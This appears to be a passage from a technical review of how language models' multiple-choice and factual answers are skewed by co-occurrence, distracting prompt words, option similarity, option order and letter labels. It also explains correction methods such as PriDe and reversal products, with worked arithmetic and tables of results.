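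In another experiment, they put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and checked whether the model would then complete "The capital of France is" with "Rome". As expected, the model was less likely to answer "Rome" when France and Paris had often appeared together in its training text. But it was also less likely to do so when France and Rome had often appeared together. If appearing often with France were enough to make an answer more likely, the model should have accepted "Rome" more easily in that case. Perhaps it had also learned from those passages how France and Rome are related.

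**Two kinds of learning.** Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, argue that a model can learn that two names go together without learning how they are related. To test this, they invented countries, capitals and animals, so that no model could have seen the facts before. In one example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for its lion. They then trained existing models on one of two texts:

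- The narrative text stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings.
- The referencing text gave each fact through a temporary label. One passage could colour Copperton green and two other cities red and blue, and then mention that the capital of Andoria is green. The other cities appear with Andoria just as often within such a passage, so co-occurrence does not single out Copperton.

The first test compared the models' completions of "The capital city of Andoria is" and "The capital city of Andoria is not". After the narrative text, the models gave Copperton a higher probability than other cities, but that probability was about the same with or without "not". After the referencing text, "not" made Copperton much less likely, as it should.

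The models then answered questions about the facts:

| Model and training text | Direct question | Multiple choice | Two facts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, narrative | 100% | 58.2% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, referencing | 100% | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, narrative | 100% | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, referencing | 97.5% | 100% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 7B, narrative | 100% | 53.1% | 36.2% |
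| Gemma 7B, referencing | 95.0% | 98.8% | 81.2% |

Some questions combined two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. Others were comparisons, such as which of two cities' famous animals runs faster. On these, Llama 3 8B scored 65% after the narrative text and 84% after the referencing text.

A model processes text in a series of layers, and Zhang and colleagues then undid the training in one group of layers at a time. After narrative training, direct answers depended mostly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. This supports the idea that the model stores two different things.

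The experiment shows convincingly that a model can answer a direct question correctly having learned very little about the fact. Co-occurrence may not explain the whole difference, because the referencing text also trains the model to follow a link from one item to another and to choose among several cities, skills close to those the harder questions require. The experiment also uses only ten wordings of each fact, far fewer than a model meets in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the variety of wordings in pretraining may be why models learn common facts well.

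### A related word in the prompt

An experimenter cannot easily change how often two names appeared together in training, but can easily add a word to a prompt. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, took sentences that BERT-large completed correctly and put a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". BERT then answered "talk" instead of "fly". They compared four versions, illustrated here with a sentence about Munich's location. The last two columns show how many of the original right answers BERT lost:

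| Inserted text | Example | Birthplaces (386 facts) | Many-to-one relations (7,034 facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | "Dinosaurs?" | 11.7% | 22.1% |
| Right answer to a similar question | "Somalia?" | 44.7% | 48.3% |
| Wrong answer that BERT already ranked highly | "Prussia?" | 99.5% | 59.9% |
| The same, then 20 neutral sentences | "Prussia?" and remarks such as "Good to know." | 98.4% | 41.2% |

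A relation is many-to-one if many subjects can have the same answer, as when many cities are in the same country. The inserted word caused many more errors when it was a plausible answer, so its presence alone does not explain them. But "Prussia" was already a likely answer for BERT, and a small increase in probability can be enough to make a runner-up the top answer. Some good distractors also failed to change BERT's answer. For example, it still completed "Pigeon? A beagle is a type of ___" with "dog". The same study found that BERT completes "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", which strengthens the doubt about the negated sentences in the causal analysis.

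Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found a related effect in newer models, testing GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. Any word that had appeared in the prompt became more likely as the answer, even a random one such as "Promotion". The increase was often between 10-fold and 100-fold, but these words usually started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, so even a 100-fold increase leaves them at 0.1 or less.

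The meaning of the added text still mattered. When the question was which continent Greece is in, the false statement "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" more than the true statement "Japan is in Asia" raised the probability of "Asia". Related text could also lead a model to the correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football", but switched to "Spanish" after a sentence about Russian in Russia.

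Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences in 26 models with up to 72 billion parameters. The effect was weaker in larger models, but the prompt's influence on the probability of *other* answers was stronger, so larger models are not simply less sensitive to irrelevant text.

These experiments concern words that appear in the prompt, not a candidate's similarity to the question. A comparison question normally names both candidates once, so this effect should help both. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that closeness of meaning matters. Irrelevant words drew related content into the output of 13 models. The paper covers free continuations more than questions with a factual answer.

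### Shared words and similar options in newer models

If a model represented only the meaning of a sentence, shared words would not matter once the meaning was different. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with sets of three sentences. One could pair "The dog chased the cat" with a paraphrase, "The cat fled from the pursuing dog", and with a distractor, "The cat chased the dog", which has the same words but a different meaning. At each layer, the researchers turned every sentence into a vector of length 1 and measured the distances. For such vectors, the squared distance is

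$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$$

A cosine of 0.96, as for Canada and Ottawa above, gives a squared distance of 0.08. The model passed if the original and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor.

Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 made errors at every depth, though fewer in the later layers. Models built specifically to compare meanings were almost perfect when the distractor changed a name, but performed poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or the relation between two things. Errors in sentence vectors do not necessarily lead to wrong answers, but Rizwan and colleagues found a practical consequence: editing a fact stored in a model also changed its responses to other prompts that shared words with the edited prompt.

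Han, Park and colleagues (2026) instead studied wrong options that resemble the *right answer*. They measured the cosine similarity of options in *CHARM*, a set of role-play questions about real and fictional characters, and compared the fifth of questions with the most similar options to the fifth with the least similar. All six models they tested did worse on the questions with the most similar options. GPT-4o scored 76.0% against 80.4%, and the Llama model 49.7% against 66.0%.

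A model that picks a wrong option similar to the right one may lack exact knowledge rather than be biased toward similar options. One question in *CHARM* asks who taught the fictional chess player Beth Harmon, and its options include Mr. Shaibel the custodian and Mr. Shaibel the librarian. Choosing between them requires more exact knowledge than rejecting an unrelated person. The same explanation may apply to *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies between proverbs, in which Gemma 3 27B's error rate differed by 16.2 points between questions with closely matching wrong options and questions with random ones.

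Similarity can also raise accuracy. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, more similar distractors lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 79.7% on mathematics and from 52.3% to 21.0% on analogies, but raised it from 93.8% to 97.8% on a third task.

There is little direct evidence on how similarity between a candidate and the question affects answers. The closest recent result is from *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which found that reasoning models became less accurate and wrote longer reasoning as distracting text in the prompt became more similar to the question. But the distractors were documents and chat histories, not candidate answers, and some were deliberately difficult, so the most similar ones may also have been misleading in other ways. A clean test would vary how strongly a wrong candidate is associated with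 the question while keeping its popularity and the right answer the same. None of these experiments did that, although Lehmann and colleagues come closer with their balanced test set, which includes a co-occurrence score for each candidate.

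## Mention order and option letters

Evidence about mention order is more direct than evidence about popularity or similarity, because an experimenter can reverse the order of the candidate answers without changing anything else. Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where each candidate also has a letter.

### Moving the right answer

The basic test is to ask the same question with the right answer in every position. For example, the experimenter asks "What is the capital of Canada?" four times, with Ottawa at A, B, C and D in turn and Toronto, Montreal and Vancouver as the other options. The experimenter does the same with many other questions, then compares the model's accuracy for each position of the right answer. A model that always picks the right answer scores 100% for all four positions, while one that always picks A scores 100% when the right answer is at A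 and 0% when it is anywhere else.

Most models are somewhere in between. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions, and on the rest picks position *j* with probability *q*, whatever the options are. Its accuracy when the right answer is at position *j* is

$$a_j = k + (1-k)\,q_j$$

Suppose that when a model does not know the answer to a four-option question, it picks the first option 40% of the time, the second 30%, the third 20% and the fourth 10%. If it knows 60% of the answers, its accuracy is 76% when the correct option is first, 72% when it is second, 68% when it is third and 64% when it is fourth, a gap of 12 points between the best and worst positions. If it knows 95% of the answers, the gap is only 1.5 points, although its preference for early positions is just as strong. A small gap can therefore mean that a model has no preference or that it rarely has to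 guess.

The formula also explains why ordinary test scores do not reveal a model's preference for certain positions. When right answers fall equally often on all four positions, average accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, whatever the preference.

The effects of an option's letter and its position are hard to separate because the two normally change together. Moving Ottawa from A to D, for example, also moves it from the top of the list. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of video questions, points out that reordering the options cannot separate the effects, because "A" stays in the first position. To separate them, an experimenter has to reassign the letters while keeping the options in place. Questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" avoid the problem because they have no letters.

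### The first measurements

Two studies from 2023 made this weakness widely known. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. They looked for the order of options that would make the model right on each question, and the order that would make it wrong:

| Test | GPT-4, usual order | GPT-4, worst to best | InstructGPT, usual order | InstructGPT, worst to best |
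|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 84.3% | 71.7–94.6% | 72.3% | 48.3–91.4% |
| Logical deduction | 92.3% | 84.2–97.3% | 64.0% | 24.6–98.7% |
| Abstract algebra | 57.0% | 27.0–80.0% | 33.0% | 2.0–72.0% |
| High-school chemistry | 71.9% | 48.3–90.1% | 44.8% | 16.3–82.8% |
| Professional law | 66.1% | 53.4–78.2% | 48.6% | 23.7–74.3% |

These ranges are much wider than any real test would produce, because the researchers used the right answers to choose a separate order for each question. A model can also have a wide range without preferring any position. If it guessed at random in each of the 24 possible orders of four options, it would almost always be right at least once and wrong at least once on each question, so its range would run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

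Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that order matters mainly when a model is undecided between its top two or three options. In one order-sensitive question, about what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale, the leading options were "overpriced" and "expensive". The ranges were also wider on tests where the models made more errors. For over 94% of the sensitive questions, the models agreed that more than one option could be a highly probable answer. That figure means little without a comparison, since the models might agree just as often about questions where order made no difference.

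Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, studied 20 models and put the right answer in the same position for every question. They used MMLU, a widely used test with four-option questions on 57 subjects. These are four of the results:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
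| Falcon-Instruct 40B | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Llama 30B scored 14 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo with the options in their original order, but above it when every right answer was at A. The favoured position differed between models, even between Llama models of different sizes trained on the same data, but each model tended to favour similar letters across subjects.

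For the open models, Zheng and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to the tokens A, B, C and D, instead of reading a written answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) examined whether this method exaggerates the problem in models tuned to follow instructions, and concluded that these models' choices are more robust when taken from the answers they write out. Some of the large effects from 2023 may therefore reflect how the answers were read.

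### Letter or place

To find out whether option letters or positions cause the bias, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters in one test, so that the list might begin with C, and removed them in another. They measured the bias by the standard deviation of accuracy across the positions of the right answer, which is zero when a model does equally well wherever the answer is. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that the main cause is a preference for certain letter tokens, and that preferences for positions are weaker and less regular.

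Two things weaken this conclusion. First, some models did not follow the pattern, such as Llama 2 13B, whose deviation rose from 7.5 to 9.6 points without letters. Second, removing the letters also changes how the model answers, because it can no longer reply with one token. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out the whole option, and for the open models the researchers compared the probabilities of the full option texts. The improvement could come from removing the letters or from the change in how the model answers.

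Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, kept the letters and reversed either the letters, the order of the options, or both. They then counted how often a model's answer changed. The last three columns give the share of MMLU answers that did:

| What they reversed | Options after the change | PaLM 2 | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only | D. Toronto, C. Ottawa, B. Montreal, A. Vancouver | 15.9% | 19.0% | 24.2% |
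| Order only | D. Vancouver, C. Montreal, B. Ottawa, A. Toronto | 25.6% | 32.1% | 31.0% |
| Contents against fixed letters | A. Vancouver, B. Montreal, C. Ottawa, D. Toronto | 32.1% | 36.3% | 28.8% |

Across six tests, these three commercial models were more sensitive to the order of the options than to their letters in 17 of 18 cases. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

The two studies' apparently conflicting results for GPT-3.5 come from different versions of the model and different measures. Wei and colleagues counted every change of answer, including changes that favour early places on one question and late places on another. These changes cancel out in Zheng and colleagues' measure, which detects only a consistent preference. The results could both be right if place causes more changes of answer and letters cause more of the consistent bias.

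A cleaner design varies letter and position independently. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, gave GPT-4 a set of items, such as a list of countries, and asked which of two other sets was closer to it. Each pair of candidate sets appeared in both orders and with both assignments of letters, so an unbiased model would choose each position and each letter half the time. GPT-4 chose the candidate mentioned first in 63% of cases and the one labelled B rather than C in 74%.

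The two preferences also interacted. Replacing the letter labels with the symbols % and * weakened GPT-4's preference for a particular label but strengthened its preference for the first position. It chose the first candidate in 54% of cases with letters and 73% with symbols. In the most ordinary version, where the sets appeared as A, B and C and the question asked which was closer, GPT-4 chose B 92% of the time.

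These percentages probably overstate what would happen with factual questions. Whether one list of countries is closer than another often has no clear answer, so the model has little knowledge to outweigh the cues. The experiment still shows that an option's letter and its place can both influence the same model. It used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and Llama 3.1 showed both preferences too.

### Dividing out the preference

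Zheng and colleagues also proposed a way to correct for the bias, called PriDe. It treats the probability that a model gives to a letter as the product of two parts, a preference for the letter and a judgement of the option beside it:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(i) = \frac{P_{\text{letter}}(i)\times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option at } i)}{Z}$$

*Z* is the number that makes the letters' probabilities add up to one. The letter part also includes any preference for a position, because each letter always appears in the same position.

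An invented example with two options shows how to separate the parts. Suppose a model answers the question about France and Brazil as follows:

| Options | Probability of A | Probability of B | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. France, B. Brazil | 60.0% | 40.0% | 1.5 |
| A. Brazil, B. France | 85.7% | 14.3% | 6 |

The model answers A both times, so it picks France in one order and Brazil in the other. The odds in each row are the preference for A over B multiplied by the judgement of the contents. In the top row the judgement compares France with Brazil, and in the bottom row it compares Brazil with France, which is the inverse. Multiplying the two rows therefore cancels the judgement and leaves the preference squared:

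$$1.5 \times 6 = 9, \qquad \sqrt{9} = 3$$

The model's bias towards the letter A over B is 3 to 1, or 75% to 25%, whatever the options are. Dividing the odds in the top row by 3 to remove this bias gives 0.5, or 2 to 1 for Brazil over France. The bottom row gives 6/3 = 2, which is also 2 to 1 for Brazil. The corrected answer is Brazil in both orders, with a probability of 67%.

With four options, the method rotates the contents through four orders, so that every option appears beside every letter once. It then averages the logarithms of each letter's probabilities:

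$$P_{\text{letter}}(i) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{\text{orders}} \log P_{\text{observed}}(i)\right)$$

The contents again contribute the same amount to every letter, so their effect cancels when the four results are scaled to add up to one. None of this requires knowing the right answers.

Asking every question in four orders would quadruple the cost. PriDe instead estimates the preference on a small sample, for instance 5% of the questions, and assumes that the average applies to the rest, which need only one run each. The total cost is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 times the usual one. On MMLU this had the following effects:

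| Model | Deviation before | Deviation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0 | 5.5 | 35.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama 30B | 8.5 | 3.6 | 53.1% | 54.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 2.8 | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.1 | 5.7 | 64.0% | 64.3% |

The correction helps most where the bias is large. It slightly increased the bias of Llama 2 70B, perhaps because that bias was already small and an average over a small sample is too crude to correct it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, asking every question in four orders and averaging the results, a remedy covered in a later section, reduced the deviation to 1.1 and raised accuracy to 69.8%.

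PriDe assumes that a model's preference for a letter is the same whatever option stands beside it. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture instead that the favoured position depends on the question. Multiplying the preference for the letter by the preference for the answer still explains why the bias is less likely to change confident answers. If a model favours Brazil by 100 to 1, a 3 to 1 preference for the other letter cannot change its answer. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, usually to the model's second choice.

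### Newer and larger models

The most complete recent test is by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They put all 14,042 MMLU questions to eight models, with the right answer fixed at A, B, C or D, which makes 56,168 prompts per run. Each model answered in four ways: directly, directly after five examples, after the instruction "Let's think step by step", and after five examples that included reasoning. Thinking mode was off. The table gives the gap between the best and the worst position, in percentage points:

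| Model | Direct | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (685B) | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
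| DeepSeek V4 (1.6T) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (size unpublished) | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 4.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased. In their figures, the smallest model is clearly more biased than the rest, but above it bias does not fall steadily with size. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 has the lowest average bias. When the models answer directly, the 235-billion version has larger gaps than the 8-billion version, and DeepSeek V4 has a larger gap than V3.2.

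The models' design may explain part of this. Qwen3 30B and 235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, about 3 billion and 22 billion respectively. Ranking the five Qwen3 models by parameters used per token gives averages of 20.7, 8.2, 5.4, 6.6 and 3.8, which is closer to a steady decline. The 235B model's direct gap of 12.1 points still doesn't fit this pattern.

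Adding five examples without reasoning to the prompt reduced the gap in five models but increased it in Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.2. The 1.7B model's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the right answer moved from A to B. The examples stayed the same throughout, and Li and colleagues note that the answer letters in them may not be evenly distributed. If they aren't, a model that picks up a preference for certain letters from the examples would do well at some positions and badly at others.

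Telling the models to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) reduced the direct gap in six of the eight. It left GPT-5.2's gap unchanged and increased DeepSeek V3.2's by 1.8 points. Adding five examples with worked reasoning brought the gap below 4 points in most models, but GPT-5.2's rose to 8.1 points, its largest in English.

**Other languages.** The same study used professional translations of MMLU questions for a smaller test in four other languages, with 1,425 questions in each. These are the gaps with the step-by-step instruction:

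| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
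| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Most gaps are larger than in English. Gaps of two or three points may be partly chance, because the samples are about a tenth of the size, but a gap of 20 points is not. If the models know less in these languages, they would guess more often, which would widen the gaps, but this cannot be the whole explanation because the large gaps are so irregular. GPT-5.2 has a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese but only 6.0 in Arabic and Japanese, and Qwen3 32B has a gap of 29.5 in Arabic but 2.6 in Chinese. These differences suggest that the particular combination of model, language and prompt also matters.

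Li and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly immune to position bias. Their evidence for multiple-choice questions comes from two models. DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy varied less across positions with thinking mode on. DeepSeek V4's accuracy already varied so little with the step-by-step instruction that thinking mode could hardly reduce the variation, and its accuracy was lower with thinking mode on than off. Long reasoning could narrow the accuracy gap between positions by weakening the model's preference for a position or by letting it solve more questions, but we cannot distinguish between these effects from accuracies at four positions alone.

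The study also tested the order of documents. Each prompt contained 20 documents, and the researchers put the one with the answer in each of five positions. In English, accuracy varied by 2.1 to 6.8 points with the document's position, and most models did best when it was near the beginning or the end. In the multiple-choice tests, by contrast, accuracy was generally highest when the correct answer came first.

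### A small gap can hide a strong preference

Option order can have almost no effect on the score of a model that answers nearly every question correctly. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test barely affected the strongest models. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before and 98.7% after, and the scores of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

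Equal accuracies before and after shuffling are weak evidence that order has no effect, because random shuffling spreads the right answers over all the positions, so a biased model would also score about the same both times. Changes on individual questions are more informative, and only five of GPT-5's answers switched between right and wrong. Order hardly affects GPT-5's answers on this set of questions, but the model also rarely has to guess on them.

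To see how a capable model guesses, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) hid the text of 400 questions from a Ukrainian exam for aspiring judges and showed models only the four options for each. The researchers put the right option in each position in turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time when the answer was at A and 65.0% when it was at D. Across all the prompts, it chose the first position 7.7% of the time and the last 45.0%.

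If a model in this test ignores what the options say, its accuracy when the correct answer is at a given position equals how often it picks that position, so the four accuracies must add up to 1. A higher sum shows that the model gets some information from the options, for example because a wrong one misstates the law. The sums were 1.09 for Amazon's Nova Pro, 1.43 for Sonnet 4.6 and 2.01 for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 picked the four positions almost equally often and was right about half the time at each of them. Recent models therefore do not necessarily have a strong preference for a position, even without a question to answer.

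The researchers also replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters or digits. Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option between 9.0% and 9.8% of the time with all three sets of labels, which suggests that it avoids the first position rather than the token "A". How often it chose the last option varied more, from 31.0% with digits to 47.7% with Cyrillic letters. But the labels stayed in their usual order, so the results would be the same if the model avoided whichever label begins a series.

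A preference for certain answer positions can also affect accuracy when the model sees the question. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) measured which positions Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, tended not to choose. When they put the right answers to MMLU questions only in those positions, the model's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%.

### Copying the pattern of the examples

The examples in a prompt can give a model a preference it did not have before. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, isolated this effect with NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 meaningless questions. Each question is a string of 5 to 20 random words, and each of its four options is one to six random words. The researchers picked one option at random as the "right" answer, so a model cannot know it and should score 25%.

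Thirteen open models, none with much more than 30 billion parameters, answered these questions after seeing five examples from a separate set. All of them scored about 25% when the right answers were in their original random positions. The researchers then moved the right answer to the same position in every question, including the examples, so if the answer to all five examples was C, the answer to the next question was also C. Several models then scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%.

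GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, referred to the examples' answers in its written reasoning. Qwen3 8B consistently scored above 50% without mentioning them. Gemma 3 27B benefited less reliably, with a median of about 50%.

The experiment shows that a model can score points by copying the pattern in the examples if the test's right answers are in the same position. This makes the large effects of five examples in Li and colleagues' results easier to understand. Copying is a sensible response to a meaningless question, since the examples are the only evidence available, so the experiment does not show that a model would follow the examples when it knows the answer.

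Nowak and colleagues then tried to make the pattern harder to use. They replaced the letters with dashes, so that all options had the same label, and asked the model to write out the chosen option in full. A small model converted the written answer and the four options into vectors, and the option with the highest cosine similarity counted as the choice. Testing each change separately gave these results:

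| Labels | Form of the answer | Result on NonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Letter | No model near 25% in every position |
| Dashes | Letter | Lower scores, but some models still consistently high |
| Letters | Written out | Six of 13 models average close to 25% |
| Dashes | Written out | Eight of 13 models average about 25% |

Writing out the answer helped more than removing the letters. A model that has seen "C" five times can repeat it without using the options, but to write out the third option it has to find the third line and copy different words each time. The positional pattern remains, however, and Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B still scored well above 25% in every position.

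On five real tests, the new format reduced the variance of accuracy across positions to about a third of its former value on average. The variance fell to 11% of its former value on a test of common sense but stayed almost the same (99%) on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. On four of the five tests, the researchers had again moved the answers in the examples along with those in the questions, so much of the improvement may come from blocking a pattern that ordinary prompts do not contain. They left the examples alone on the fifth test, GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The variance there fell to about half on average, and accuracy became more even across positions for 9 of the 13 models.

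## How order effects are counted, and what the counts can hide

Reordering the options can change a model's answers often or rarely, and the changed answers can concentrate on one letter or spread across all of them. Many measures of order effects combine the frequency and concentration of these changes into one number. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) proves that one such number is exactly the product of the two, so models that behave differently can get the same score.

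### Counting flips

Ok and colleagues put each question to a model once for every rotation of its options. A four-option question then has four versions, and every option stands beside every letter once. In one of their examples, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, had to say which type of energy a radiator gives off:

| Version | A | B | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heat | light | solar | electrical | A (heat) |
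| 2 | electrical | heat | light | solar | A (electrical) |
| 3 | solar | electrical | heat | light | A (solar) |
| 4 | light | solar | electrical | heat | A (light) |

A question flips if the model chooses answers with different content in different versions of the question. This one flips even though the model answered A every time, because A did not label the same answer in every version. The flip rate is the share of questions that flip, and it can be calculated without knowing the right answers.

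If Phi-3-mini had chosen the same answer in all four versions, whether heat or light, it would have used each of the letters A, B, C and D once. A question whose answer doesn't flip therefore adds equally to each letter's count, whether the model is right or wrong, so only questions whose answers flip can make the letter counts uneven.

### Flip rate times positional skew

Let *F* be the flip rate, *K* the number of options, and *g* the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on a given letter *r*. The share of all answers on that letter is then

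$$f_r = (1-F)\,\frac{1}{K} + F\,g_r$$

Subtracting 1/*K*, the share each letter would get if the answers were even, leaves

$$f_r - \frac{1}{K} = F\left(g_r - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Each letter's deviation from an even share is the flip rate times its deviation among the flipping questions. The standard deviation over the letters, which summarises the size of these deviations, shrinks by the same factor:

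$$SD(f) = F \times SD(g)$$

The left side measures how unevenly all the chosen answers are spread across the letters. *SD*(*g*), the positional skew, measures the same thing for the answers to flipping questions only.

Two invented models show how the same unevenness can arise in different ways:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 20% | 40% |
| Flipping questions' answers on A, B, C, D | 55, 15, 15, 15% | 40, 20, 20, 20% |
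| Positional skew | 0.1732 | 0.0866 |
| All answers on A, B, C, D | 31, 23, 23, 23% | 31, 23, 23, 23% |
| Unevenness | 0.0346 | 0.0346 |

For model X, the deviations from 25% are +0.30 for one letter and −0.10 for each of the other three. Their squares average (0.09 + 3 × 0.01)/4 = 0.03. The square root of that is 0.1732, and multiplying by 0.20 gives 0.0346. Model Y changes its answer on twice as many questions as model X, but the two models have identical overall letter counts.

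The identity is arithmetic, so it does not explain why a model flips or favours a letter. It holds for any set of orders in which every option appears in every position equally often. When Ok and colleagues instead drew four random orders for each question, the product was typically off from the true unevenness by about 16%.

An accuracy gap between positions, like those in the previous section, can't be larger than the flip rate. If a model's answer to a question doesn't change, it is right in every version or wrong in every version, so the question adds nothing to the gap. Qwen3 1.7B had a 15.3-point gap when it answered directly, so its answers changed on at least 15.3% of the questions.

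### What flips and skew reflect

Ok and colleagues measured both factors in 41 open models from 2024 and 2025, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 tests with two, four or ten options. The models answered without any reasoning, and the letter with the highest probability counted as the answer.

The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Flips were also concentrated on questions where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities. In a random pair of one question that flipped and one that didn't, the one that flipped had the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time. Among questions that a model got wrong in every order, the figure was still 76%. Flips therefore seem to reflect uncertainty and not only low accuracy, though nobody tested this by manipulating the uncertainty.

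The skew had a much weaker correlation with accuracy (−0.33) but closely followed the model's preference for certain letters. That preference was estimated with PriDe, the correction described under option letters. For four-option tests, the typical cosine similarity between the estimated preference and the lean of the answers that flipped was 0.87. It fell to −0.10 when the researchers shuffled the estimate's letters. Dividing out the real estimate lowered the skew, while dividing out the shuffled one raised it.

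Unevenness and flip rate can change in opposite directions when a model is tuned. Ok and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions and found this in about one in six of the pairs where both measures clearly changed. Tuning usually reduces flips, but the remaining flips can favour one letter so strongly that unevenness still rises.

### Two corrections with different effects

PriDe divides out an average letter preference within each order. Wei and colleagues proposed the reversal product, which multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order and chooses the option with the largest product.

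Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C. Suppose a model's letter preference multiplies the probability of the option at A by 8, at B by 4, at C by 2 and at D by 1. Over the two orders, every option gets a combined factor of 8 (8 × 1, 4 × 2, 2 × 4 or 1 × 8), so the preference cancels. But if the preference only triples the probability of the option at A, the two end options get a combined factor of 3 and the middle two get 1, so part of the preference remains.

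These are the average results on tests with at least three options. The changes in skew and flip rate are geometric averages:

| | No correction | PriDe | Reversal product | PriDe, then reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in positional skew | – | −32% | −24% | −37% |
| Change in flip rate | – | 0% | −42% | −42% |
| Accuracy gap between best and worst position | 16.7 points | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
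| Pairs of models whose ranking depends on the order | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Change in accuracy | – | +0.5 points | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in questions with one constant wrong answer | – | +0.3 points | +6.2 | +6.6 |

PriDe and the reversal product do about equally well on the accuracy gap, but PriDe barely changes how often answers flip. It stopped 3.5% of questions from flipping and caused another 2.7% to start flipping.

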